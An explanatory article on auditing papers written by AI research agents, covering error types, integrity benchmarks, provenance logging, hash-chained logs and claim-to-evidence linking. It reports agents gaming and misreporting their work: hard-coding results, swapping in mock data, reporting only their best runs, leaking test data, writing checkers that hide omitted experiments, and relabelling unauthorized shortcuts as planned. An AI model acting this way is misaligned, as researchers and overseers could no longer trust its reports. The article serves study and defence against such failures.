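# Auditing and Verifying Claims in AI-Generated Research

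## What an audit checks and which errors it looks for

A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. Auditing its work means comparing the paper with the materials behind it and deciding, statement by statement, whether those materials support the text. Auditing overlaps with peer review, but a referee usually sees only the paper and judges its merit, while an auditor needs the code and records and doesn't have to judge whether the study was worth doing.

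Machines took part in research well before language models. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes the Robot Scientist, a 2004 laboratory system that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. It logged them in machine-readable form so that anyone could trace a claim back to its origin. Agents built on language models handle a much wider range of research, but their claims are not guaranteed to be traceable in this way. Since Chris Lu and colleagues presented the AI Scientist in 2024, several groups have built systems that go from an idea to a complete manuscript, and readers of those manuscripts have seldom seen the experiments happen.

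### What the agent hands over

A full submission consists of the paper, the code that ran the experiments, and the logs and result files the code produced. Code, data, logs, result files and any trained model weights are together called artifacts. A run is one execution of an experiment with a fixed code version, data, settings and random seed (the number that determines the experiment's random choices). *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research agents, required the paper, code and logs from every agent tested. Many systems provide less. Of the 24 runnable systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces that let an outsider follow a run. Without those traces, an auditor can still read the code and rerun it, but can't tell which run produced the number in the table.

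A claim is one checkable statement in a paper, and a paper usually contains many. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) counted 14,577 numbers with at least two significant digits in 99 of the papers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, or about 147 per paper. Some of these numbers are settings rather than results.

Numerical claims report a measured quantity, and the evidence for them is in the result files. Methodological claims describe what the agent did, such as how many passes it made over the training data, how many seeds it used, and which baselines (older methods) it compared against. The auditor needs the code and the logs to check these. Cited claims attribute a finding to earlier work, so the auditor checks that the work exists and contains the finding. Concluding claims generalize from the numbers, as in "the method transfers to other metals", and no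 single file is enough to verify them.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes an automated audit that looks up every named function in the source files, compares the stated parameters with the configuration, and checks that each reference has a PDF file and is cited in the article. Each check is narrow. A reference whose PDF is in the folder passes even if the paper has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

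### The errors

The same errors recur in agent-written papers. In each case, the paper does not match the research record or reality, and none requires intent to deceive.

- Invented number: nothing the agent computed stands behind it. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 each submitted a paper with results that someone reading the code would find typed in as fixed values, presented as computed.
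- Misattributed number: the value exists in the artifacts but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper on quantum circuits that gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57; the only match in the files was a timing line, 1.57 seconds for one step.
- Method described but not implemented: a paper describes a term in its physical model that the final simulation never applies.
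- Mock data in place of real data: a download fails, the agent fills the table with random values so that the remaining code will run, and the paper still names the real dataset.
- Impossible statistic: twenty people give whole-number ratings and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The mean of twenty whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05.
- Non-existent or unsupportive citation: the reference matches no publication, or it matches a real study of speed that the paper cites for a gain in accuracy.
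- Leakage, meaning information from the test data that reaches the model or the choices made in training: an agent tries several stopping points, keeps the one with the best test score, and reports that score as performance on unseen data.
- Selective reporting: in InnovationEval, an Epoch AI study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one per dataset, and disclosed the selection in passing or not at all.
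- Conclusion stronger than the evidence: DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to show that a new formula beat an older one on both energy and force error. It improved only the force error, and marked the item as done.
- Omitted information: a paper gives an average and leaves out how many runs went into it, or that some runs crashed.

In agent-written papers, misattributed numbers may be more common than invented ones, although commentary tends to focus on fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 were misattributed, meaning that the number was in the files but did not support the claim, and six had no source in the files. After correction for how the sample was drawn, the misattributed share was 81%. Even the six may not be inventions, since an agent can compute a value and quote it without saving it. These findings come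 from one benchmark, and the labellers were members of the research team. Still, an auditor who only searches the files for a suspicious number should expect to find it, whether or not the claim is sound.

Some mismatches show up only when an audit compares the work with the agent's original plan. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) counts cases where the plan names a baseline that the code lacks, or specifies an ablation (a run with one component removed) that the agent never ran. These gaps appeared in 33.3% of the papers from the agent Kimi Code, 20.5% of those from Codex and 17.9% of those from Claude Code. Codex nonetheless had the fewest fabricated results, partly because it often framed its papers as pilot studies. This framing lowers the error count but also leaves less evidence for any conclusion, so a clean audit does not measure how much a paper establishes.

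### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* is the fullest public record of such failures. Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, nearly all with present or past ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, and collected 15 of their papers in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. For each paper, the scientist proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published and stated what it would have to show to succeed. About half of these problems are exploratory, such as one that requires the agent to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

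Claude-Opus-5 drafted the task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents saw every condition in advance, including the rule that each number in the paper must trace to a log entry, so no hidden requirement explains the results. They also had internet access, ample hardware, and no time limit, and they could be relaunched up to five times to review and improve their work.

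An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each submission against a fixed rubric on three conditions: integrity (the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims), completeness (the required files are present) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's standard). The judge read each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the submission passed it in at least three readings. A submission failed a condition if it missed any of that condition's criteria.

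Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, which gave 135 submissions. None met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Submissions passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
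| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

Requiring a submission to meet all of its roughly 18 integrity criteria is harsh, and this rule accounts for some of the failures among the top three agents. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, GPT-6-Astra would pass on 13 problems and the next two agents on nine each. The other six agents would still pass on none.

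The most common faults were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradict the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that was never done (68). Twenty-three submissions used held-out data during development, 21 made misleading comparisons or conclusions, 15 misreported baselines and two hard-coded results. The required records (a timestamped plan, logs for each seed and a list of what the agent had tried) were inadequate in 128 cases. Only one submission, from GPT-6-Astra, was complete, and none met the scientist's bar.

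The reliability of the figure of 114 depends on the judge, which was also one of the nine agents and ranked first. Lee and colleagues checked the pipeline against the original authors, who read anonymised follow-ups to their own papers, and its verdicts matched all 41 of their judgments on whether a follow-up had met its goal. But those authors were not asked to trace numbers through logs, so the check is weak evidence for the accuracy of the integrity verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions using the same rubric with Claude-Opus-5.5 as judge, and it passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so the ranking does not seem to be due to favouritism alone, but the pass count clearly depends on the judge.

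Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions to see how the agents went wrong. In 58 of them, an agent accepted a weak check as proof that a requirement was met. For instance, Claude-Fable-5 planned a set of experiments at two sizes but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete and missed the four omitted experiments.

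In 34 records the agent recognised that it had missed an objective and reported the shortfall without going back to fix it. This is not necessarily dishonest, but it falls short of the standard expected of a scientist. In 21 records the agent reduced the task without authorization. On a plasma problem, Kimi-K3 found that its reduced simulation missed a tolerance set in its own plan. The plan called for one adjustment and a retest, but Kimi-K3 compared only the trends and described this fallback as part of the plan. Someone with only the final paper could not detect this.

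The agents spent about 1,943 hours on the submissions, and for any given agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones.

### Reading, re-running and repeating

An auditor can settle many claims by reading code and logs, without running anything. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes an auditing system named ReAgent, separates these static checks from checks that execute the code. It sorts the outcomes of execution into matched, mismatched, blocked and not reproduced. Labeling blocked runs separately makes sense, because a missing dataset can stop the code and leave the claim untested.

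Auditors can go further than reading a paper by repeating the work in three ways. Re-execution means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported results. Reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description to test the same claim. Replication means testing the claim again with independent choices of analysis, code or data. Fields use these words differently, so auditors should state exactly what they did.

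The difference between re-execution and reimplementation matters most when the code contains a mistake. Suppose a paper reports 87% accuracy, but its code lets some test examples into the training set. Re-execution gives 87% again, so the claim appears to hold. A programmer who reimplements the experiment from the paper's description will probably separate the two sets properly and get a lower figure, though a vague description could also lower it. Replication on freshly collected data is a broader test of whether the method works on examples that played no part in the original study.

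### How far to trust an alarm

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of real errors that a check finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. Some checks look for sound claims instead, so their published precision is the share of the claims they approve that are sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report 92% precision for a program that certifies numbers, meaning that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. Of the 31 held-out numbers that it declined to certify, 19 were also traceable, so most of those refusals would be false alarms if treated as alarms.

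Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are wrong. For example, a check might have 80% recall and wrongly flag 10% of sound claims. In a paper with 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, it would on average catch 16 wrong claims and flag 8 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. If only 2 claims were wrong, it would on average catch 1.6 and flag 9.8 sound ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct. If none were wrong, it would still flag 10 sound claims on average.

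With $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of sound claims wrongly flagged,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

At a base rate of 2%, the check would have to flag only about 0.8% of sound claims, instead of 10%, to be as precise as it was at a base rate of 20%.

Both cases are realistic. *FabScore*, a framework for checking papers against their code, put the share of fabricated claims at 21.2% over 144 papers, while GPT-6-Astra missed only about 2% of the integrity criteria in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. One rate counts claims and the other counts criteria, but the gap suggests that the same tool could be right most of the time on one agent's papers and wrong most of the time on another's.

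The base rate is orders of magnitude lower for fabricated references. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones would have raised about 971,000 false alarms. The audit's system reached 91% precision, which at that base rate means it almost never flagged a genuine reference.

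Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per paper or per reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the same team's rate per paper, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026. A single paper can contain dozens of references, so this rate can't be compared directly with a rate per reference. An auditor can get a rough base rate for a new agent with little effort by tracing a few dozen randomly chosen claims by hand before using an automated check.

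## Recording experiments so that results can be traced

An auditor can trace a claim only if there is a record of the experiments behind it. A provenance record lists the run, code, data and settings that produced a given result, so the auditor can work back from a number in a table to the underlying files.

A usable record fits on a few lines. This invented example, with its fingerprints shortened, covers one training run.

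| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and parent run | r-0142, modified from r-0137 |
| Code version | commit 4e91c07, no uncommitted changes |
| Data fingerprint | train.csv 9f2c…41ab, test.csv 07d8…c35e |
| Settings | learning rate 0.001, batch size 64, 20 epochs |
| Seed | 3 |
| Environment | Python 3.12.4, PyTorch 2.7.1, one A100 GPU |
| Command | python train.py --config base.yaml --seed 3 |
| Output | metrics.json a61b…90f4, test accuracy 80.6% |
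| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02 to 10:47 UTC |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single character changes the code, so files with matching fingerprints are identical. An auditor can therefore quickly check for mock data by downloading the public dataset and comparing its fingerprint with the recorded one. The commit number identifies the code in a similar way, but only if nobody edited the files after saving that version, so the record also notes uncommitted changes.

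The environment field matters when someone tries to run the code. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software installed successfully. Of these, only 1,203 ran without an error and 879 reproduced the original result. Missing or broken libraries were the most common cause of failure.

The parent run matters because an agent makes many attempts in sequence, and the last is often not the best. In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) had an agent at the video company Kuaishou adapt modules from 30 papers to a recommendation model over several rounds. In 22 of the 30 cases, the final round scored below an earlier one. An auditor who assumes that the final run produced the number in the paper will often check the wrong run. Abandoned runs need records too,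 because an auditor needs the full list to see that a reported result was, say, the best of forty runs.

Some laboratories already keep records like this routinely. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which every run has a unique ID and every configuration is code in a single repository. Staff can trace a model checkpoint back to its training run, and a piece of training text back to its source document. Poolside's AI agents launch experiments through the same system, so their runs can be traced in the same way.

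### PROV, MLflow and PROV-AGENT

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes PROV, a standard vocabulary for such records, which has three basic categories. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, including people, ordinary software and AI systems.

In PROV terms, run r-0142 is an activity. It *used* train.csv and test.csv, metrics.json *was generated by* it, and it *was associated with* the research agent that launched it. If a second activity reads metrics.json and builds a table for the paper, an auditor can follow the links backwards from the table to the data. If test.csv later turns out to contain training examples, the auditor can follow the same links forwards to every table the error affects.

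Experiment trackers such as MLflow store much of this information, including runs, parameters, metrics and output files. The training script usually supplies the values, so if it contains a hard-coded accuracy of 87%, the tracker will store 87%. Trackers also organise their records by run, which makes it easy to find the run that produced a metric, but they do not ordinarily link the metric to the sentence that quotes it.

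Neither PROV nor a standard tracker has a record type for a language model's decisions. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover them, adding records for the prompt, the model and its settings, each call to the model, the response, and each tool the AI agent runs. It also links each tool's execution to the model calls that informed it. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses the control settings for each layer partly based on its earlier choices. If layer 40 comes out badly, an engineer can follow the links back to see whether a decision at layer 12 caused the problem. The evaluation is only a demonstration, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

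A stored prompt and response show what went into the model and what came out, but not why the model chose as it did. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, citing earlier research.

### Declared and observed capture

In declared capture, the agent reports what it did, for example by keeping a lab notebook or listing the files it used. This takes little effort, and a notebook can include things that a recorder could not capture, such as the agent's stated reason for dropping a baseline. The weakness is that the same agent writes both the record and the paper. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research integrity, describes agents that use mock data after a failed run, and an agent that hides this in its paper may well hide it in its notebook.

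In observed capture, a separate program watches files and commands. K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, combines this with a notebook in which its agent, Kady, writes down hypotheses, methods and decisions. The application logs every action Kady takes, with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model in use, and a SHA-256 fingerprint of each file read or written.

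Running a script is harder to record than opening a file, because the recorder has no access to what happens inside the script. K-Dense BYOK compares the working folder before and after the command and attributes any changes to that command. It labels each link between a step and a file as *observed*, *inferred* (when two commands overlapped and either could have made the change) or *declared* (when the only evidence is the model's own statement). An auditor should treat the three labels as different grades of evidence.

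Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the log. It does not record library versions, the Python version or random seeds, and it does not yet cover work on remote machines, where heavy experiments tend to run. Files over 512 MB get no fingerprint, which would leave out many sets of model weights. The team compared K-Dense BYOK with two rival platforms on 20 research prompts. Only K-Dense BYOK delivered a record of the software environment, and it did so every time. But Kady wrote those files itself, so they are declared evidence. All the researchers work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK, and they designed and scored the comparison.

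PROV-AGENT falls between the two kinds of capture. Its recording code is separate from the language model but runs inside the agent's program, where it wraps each tool and model call. Calls that bypass the wrapper would leave no record.

### Execution lineage and claim-aware traces

A complete log of runs can still leave the paper out of date. An agent may fix a bug in its data cleaning and rerun the training while an old number stays in the abstract. Execution lineage, which Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose, addresses this by treating a project as a graph of steps, each with declared inputs. The system computes an identity for every step $v$:

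$$k_v = h(\sigma_v,\; x_v,\; \{k_u : u \in \mathrm{pred}(v)\})$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the step's specification, $x_v$ is the fingerprint of its inputs, and the last term contains the identities of the steps that feed into the step. A change to the cleaning step therefore changes the identities of the training step, the table and any paragraph built from that table, and the system regenerates all of them. An unrelated literature summary keeps its identity, so the system reuses it.

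Rosen and Rosen tested the idea on policy memos, not experiments. When they edited an intermediate document, every system they compared carried the change into the final memo, but only the lineage system also kept all the intermediate documents consistent with the edit. The scheme depends on each step declaring everything it reads, so a script that opens an undeclared file would defeat it.

A sentence can misdescribe a table even if the table can be traced perfectly back to its data. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a log, called a claim-aware event trace, in which each claim has its own entry. Suppose a draft reports an accuracy of 87.4. The trace first records the experiment log and the draft, each with a fingerprint. An extraction event then adds an entry for the claim, with a pointer to the exact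 row of the results that should support it. In a checking event, the checker reads that row, finds 84.7, and records a verdict of "unsupported" with both values and the checker's version.

New entries in the trace never overwrite old ones. If the agent corrects the sentence, the old claim and its failed check remain. If a laboratory has to hide private data, it removes the content but leaves the entry, so a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence. The scheme is still an untested proposal, and Yin and colleagues leave open how finely each field should divide its work into entries.

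### A hash-chained log

All these records are files, and someone can edit a file. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next one:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

where $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $H$ is the fingerprint function. A toy version is enough to show how it works. Take the previous fingerprint (0 at the start), multiply it by 17, add the new entry's accuracy without its decimal point, and keep the last three digits. For entry 3 below, 17 × 598 + 806 = 10,972, so the fingerprint is 972. The last column shows what happens if someone raises entry 3 from 80.6 to 85.6.

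| Entry | Accuracy | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 812 | 812 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 598 | 598 |
| 3 | 80.6, changed to 85.6 | 972 | 022 |
| 4 | 79.9 | 323 | 173 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 312 | 762 |

If the forger edits only the accuracy, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 022 where the log has 972. Replacing 972 with 022 moves the mismatch to entry 4, and fixing that moves it to entry 5. With enough attempts, a forger could find a different entry with the same three-digit fingerprint, but this is not feasible with SHA-256.

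A forger who can write to the whole log has an easier option, which is to recompute entries 3 to 5. The new log is consistent and ends in 762. The auditor can detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final fingerprint, 312, kept somewhere the agent cannot write, such as a journal's server or someone else's account. The copy also exposes deletions, which could otherwise go undetected because removing entries 4 and 5 leaves a valid shorter chain. It has to leave the machine promptly because it cannot reveal changes made before then. Sending it out after each run would be reasonable.

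A hash chain shows that entries have not changed since they were logged, but it can't catch an entry that was false to begin with. If run 1 reached 71.2 and the agent logged 81.2, every later check would still pass. Observed capture helps because a recorder writes the entry instead of the agent, but a recorder that copies a results file will also copy any hard-coded number in it.

The K-Dense BYOK paper calls its notebook hash-chained in the title. It describes a log that only grows, fingerprints for the files, and an agent, Kady, with no tool for writing to the log. However, the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and Kady runs commands with the user's permissions, so a command could in principle edit the log directly. It would therefore be worth keeping an outside copy of the last fingerprint.

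### What reading the logs catches

The best-known evidence comes from a study that *Science* covered on 6 May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) carries the opening of the article, which reports a conference talk in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University said that two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, had made up data and run experiments several times while reporting only the best outcome. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*.

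In the preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory on a classification task invented so that neither system could have seen it before. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid accuracy should be no higher than about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist-v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a subset of the supplied data or generated its own dataset, rather than training on the test data, and the papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs.

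To test for selective reporting, the team gave each system's selection mechanism five candidate experiments and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) could detect four problems, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together. They tested each problem on 200 cases, half of them faulty.

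| Problem | Recall, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks chosen | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Best test result selected | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of sound cases that the auditor flagged. When it had only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance.

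In the study, log review caught 78.3% of integrity breaches overall, but the auditor also flagged 30% of sound projects. Summaries sometimes report only the first figure, rounded to about 80%. Overall accuracy was 74%. With half the cases faulty, about 72% of the alarms were correct. If only one project in ten were faulty, about 22% of the same auditor's alarms would be correct.

The auditor received the code along with the logs, and the study has no condition with logs only, so the figure also doesn't measure the effect of logs alone. The team planted some of the errors, including leakage, and edited the logs to match. The auditor was also told which problem to look for in each case, while someone auditing a new paper usually isn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model by now, though, and a stronger one might do better.

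The way an agent organises its records also seems to affect how well its claims can be checked. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that keeps checkpoints and provenance, and compares it with two others. AI auditors used each system's traces to look for wrong claims among 50 it had made, and they were less accurate on the other two systems' traces. This fits the idea that structured records are easier to audit, although the claims differed between systems and some sets may have been harder.

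*RIDAR* (2026) uses a monitor that reviews the experiment log as the agent works. The monitor judges each execution by the purpose the agent stated when starting it, which makes it harder to relabel a failed main experiment as a pilot. It also counts attempted violations that the agent abandoned only because they brought no improvement, which would leave no trace in the final paper.

All of this requires access to the logs, which outsiders seldom have. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems, chosen from 125 candidates, and found that nine (38%) release seeds or execution traces. Releasing seeds alone was enough to count, so fewer may release full traces. The pattern was much the same among the 22 systems based on language models. This is one of the survey's firmer findings, because its two coders agreed more often on which files a system had released than on subtler matters such as its autonomy.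 Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript.

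## Linking each reported number to the run that produced it

Even with complete logs and code, an auditor needs to know which log entry each number in the paper came from. If the writer recorded these links while writing, the auditor only has to follow them. Otherwise the auditor has to reconstruct them from the files.

### Executable papers

An executable paper contains or calls the code behind its results, so building the document also regenerates its numbers and figures. The approach grew out of literate programming, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1984. The programmer keeps code and explanation in one file, and software turns that file into a working program or a readable document. In 2012 Yihui Xie released knitr, which runs the R code inside a document and inserts the output into the text. Quarto, from the software company Posit, does this for Python and Julia as well.

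Research papers took up the idea piecemeal. Readers can click the figures in *The ALPS project release 2.0* (2011), a paper on software for simulating quantum materials, to download the workflow and parameters behind them. In 2020 the journal eLife began publishing some articles in a form that lets readers change and rerun the code in a browser. The tool showyourwork, from 2021, ties a whole LaTeX manuscript to its scripts and data. *Gammapy* (2023), a paper on a Python package for gamma-ray astronomy, uses it, so one command rebuilds the full manuscript and almost every figure links to the script that drew it.

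*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) presents data-to-paper, an agent that tracks which lines of code produced each output file, how those files became tables, and which table values appear in the Results section.

### A worked example

Suppose run r-0142, from the example record in the previous section, reaches 80.6% accuracy. The evaluation script can write the number to a small LaTeX file under a name, so that nobody has to copy it into the paper:

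```python
acc = 100 * correct / total
with open("numbers.tex", "w") as f:
    f.write("\\newcommand{\\accOurs}{%.1f}\n" % acc)
```

The paper loads the file and uses the name:

```latex
\input{numbers}
Our method reaches \accOurs\% accuracy on the test set.
```

LaTeX replaces the name with 80.6. If a rerun gives 79.9, the next build prints 79.9 wherever the name appears. If the script never defined the name, LaTeX raises an error.

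In LaTeX's non-stop mode, which automated builds often use, that error doesn't stop the build. LaTeX logs it, skips the name and produces a PDF with nothing in front of the percent sign. The build command should tell LaTeX to halt on the first error. It should also delete numbers.tex before the evaluation starts. Otherwise, a script that crashes halfway leaves the old file in place, and the old number goes into the paper without any error.

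This setup prevents copying mistakes, but the name can still point to the wrong result. If the script reads the metrics file of the parent run r-0137, or calculates a standard deviation where the sentence reports a mean, the build succeeds and the wrong number appears in the paper. A hard-coded value in the script would also go undetected. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark often used names like these for computed values. They think that inserting values from result files would remove most of the misattribution they saw. That seems plausible for retyped numbers, but they did not test it.

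The build doesn't check whether the words around the number fit it either. Suppose an older method scores 80.1% and the paper calls the new one "substantially better" at 80.6%. If a rerun lowers the new score to 79.9%, the table changes, but the paper still describes the new method as substantially better. The script can guard a particular comparison by halting the build unless the new method leads by more than a set margin, say one percentage point, but somebody has to choose that margin before seeing the results and write a separate test for every such sentence.

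### How often published notebooks still run

A link to code is of limited use if the code no longer runs. The best evidence on this comes from computational notebooks, which combine code, explanation and saved output in one file. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) used software to rerun the notebooks behind 3,467 biomedical articles.

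| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python with required libraries listed, so rerun attempted | 15,817 |
| All listed libraries installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the saved results again | 879 |

Only 5.6% of the attempted notebooks reproduced their results. Another 324, or 27% of those that ran to the end, produced different results, so an auditor who checked only whether the code ran would have passed them wrongly or too early. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a different software setup can change the results of the same code.

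According to the journal version of *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, 9,100 notebooks stopped with an error after their listed libraries had installed. Of these, 6,588 needed a library that was missing or would not load, and 1,249 could not open a file. A person could fix many of these errors in minutes, so the 5.6% figure applies only to runs without human help.

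Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, tested 42,546 popular notebooks from GitHub. Of these, 34,659 failed as they stood, but the team classed only 21.3% of the failures as broken beyond repair. They checked whether the notebooks ran and did not compare the output with the original. One of their repairs has a language model invent a missing input file. This is reasonable for studying what the code does, but an auditor who used it would be replacing real data with mock data.

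Saved output can also remain in a notebook after the code that produced it is gone. Nguyen and colleagues describe a tutorial notebook that calls a function it never defines. Its saved output is valid, probably because the function was still in memory after the author moved or deleted its code. The output therefore does not come from the code in the file.

People wrote most of these notebooks, and an agent can record its software environment with much less effort than a person. Keeping the result files with the code would still be sensible, because the paper can then be rebuilt from the saved values even when the training can't be rerun.

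### Chain-of-Evidence and ScientistOne

Google's research agent ScientistOne traces every factual statement in a paper, not only the numbers. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to link back to a source through recorded steps. A number must lead to a recorded output, a method description to the code that implements it, and a citation to a real publication with matching content. A conclusion must follow from other supported claims by reasoning that someone can check. Google's summary, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), divides the standard into two requirements, that every claim has a chain and that the chain supports the claim.

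ScientistOne collects its scores, logs and literature notes before it writes anything. A language model then outlines the argument and tags each factual statement with its source, such as "experimental_log.md:212" for line 212 of the log. A program checks that the tagged files exist and that the headline score matches the best run. The model rewrites or drops the statements that fail, for up to two rounds, and then turns the outline into LaTeX. Because rewording can detach a sentence from its evidence, a component called the Claim Verifier checks the finished draft again. The system then strips the tags, so an auditor needs the tagged draft to follow the links.

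In 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numbers and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the log. Meng and colleagues found that at most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches and the others were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU".

However, the test is loose. It accepts a number within 5% of a logged value up to three lines from the tagged line. A paper that reported 87.4 for a logged 84.7, the swapped digits from Yin and colleagues' example, would be off by about 3% and would pass. In a log with one line per seed, a neighbouring seed's result could also pass, because the test doesn't check that the two numbers describe the same experiment. So the 98.1% is good evidence that the claims have chains, but weaker evidence that the chains support them. The headline score has to meet a stricter test.

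Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other agents on five computer-systems problems. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per problem. The first column below has 12 papers per system because it excludes one problem whose score depends on the machine's speed.

| System | Headline score came out again | Solution broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Method matched the code |
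|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

On one problem, AI Scientist-v2 submitted a solution that scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, a score from an ablation experiment. The component that writes the paper receives summaries from every stage of the search, and Meng and colleagues traced four of the system's seven failures to this component picking a score from the wrong stage. In one of those four cases, the paper understated the result.

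ScientistOne's advantage on scores is small, since DeepScientist got 11 of 12 without this kind of linking. The gaps are larger for references and method descriptions. Some of the rivals' failures have little to do with reporting. Five of AutoResearchClaw's solutions crashed in the rerun because helper files were missing, and Meng and colleagues blame most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking on a poor fit between its design and the test problems. The systems also differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of linking.

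Meng and colleagues ran this comparison on their own system. They checked the reported failures in the first three columns by hand but did not search systematically for failures that the audit missed. The audit missed at least one, in which a ScientistOne solution used a trick that another system's paper was marked down for. Only one of five AI judges flagged the trick, so the table does not count it.

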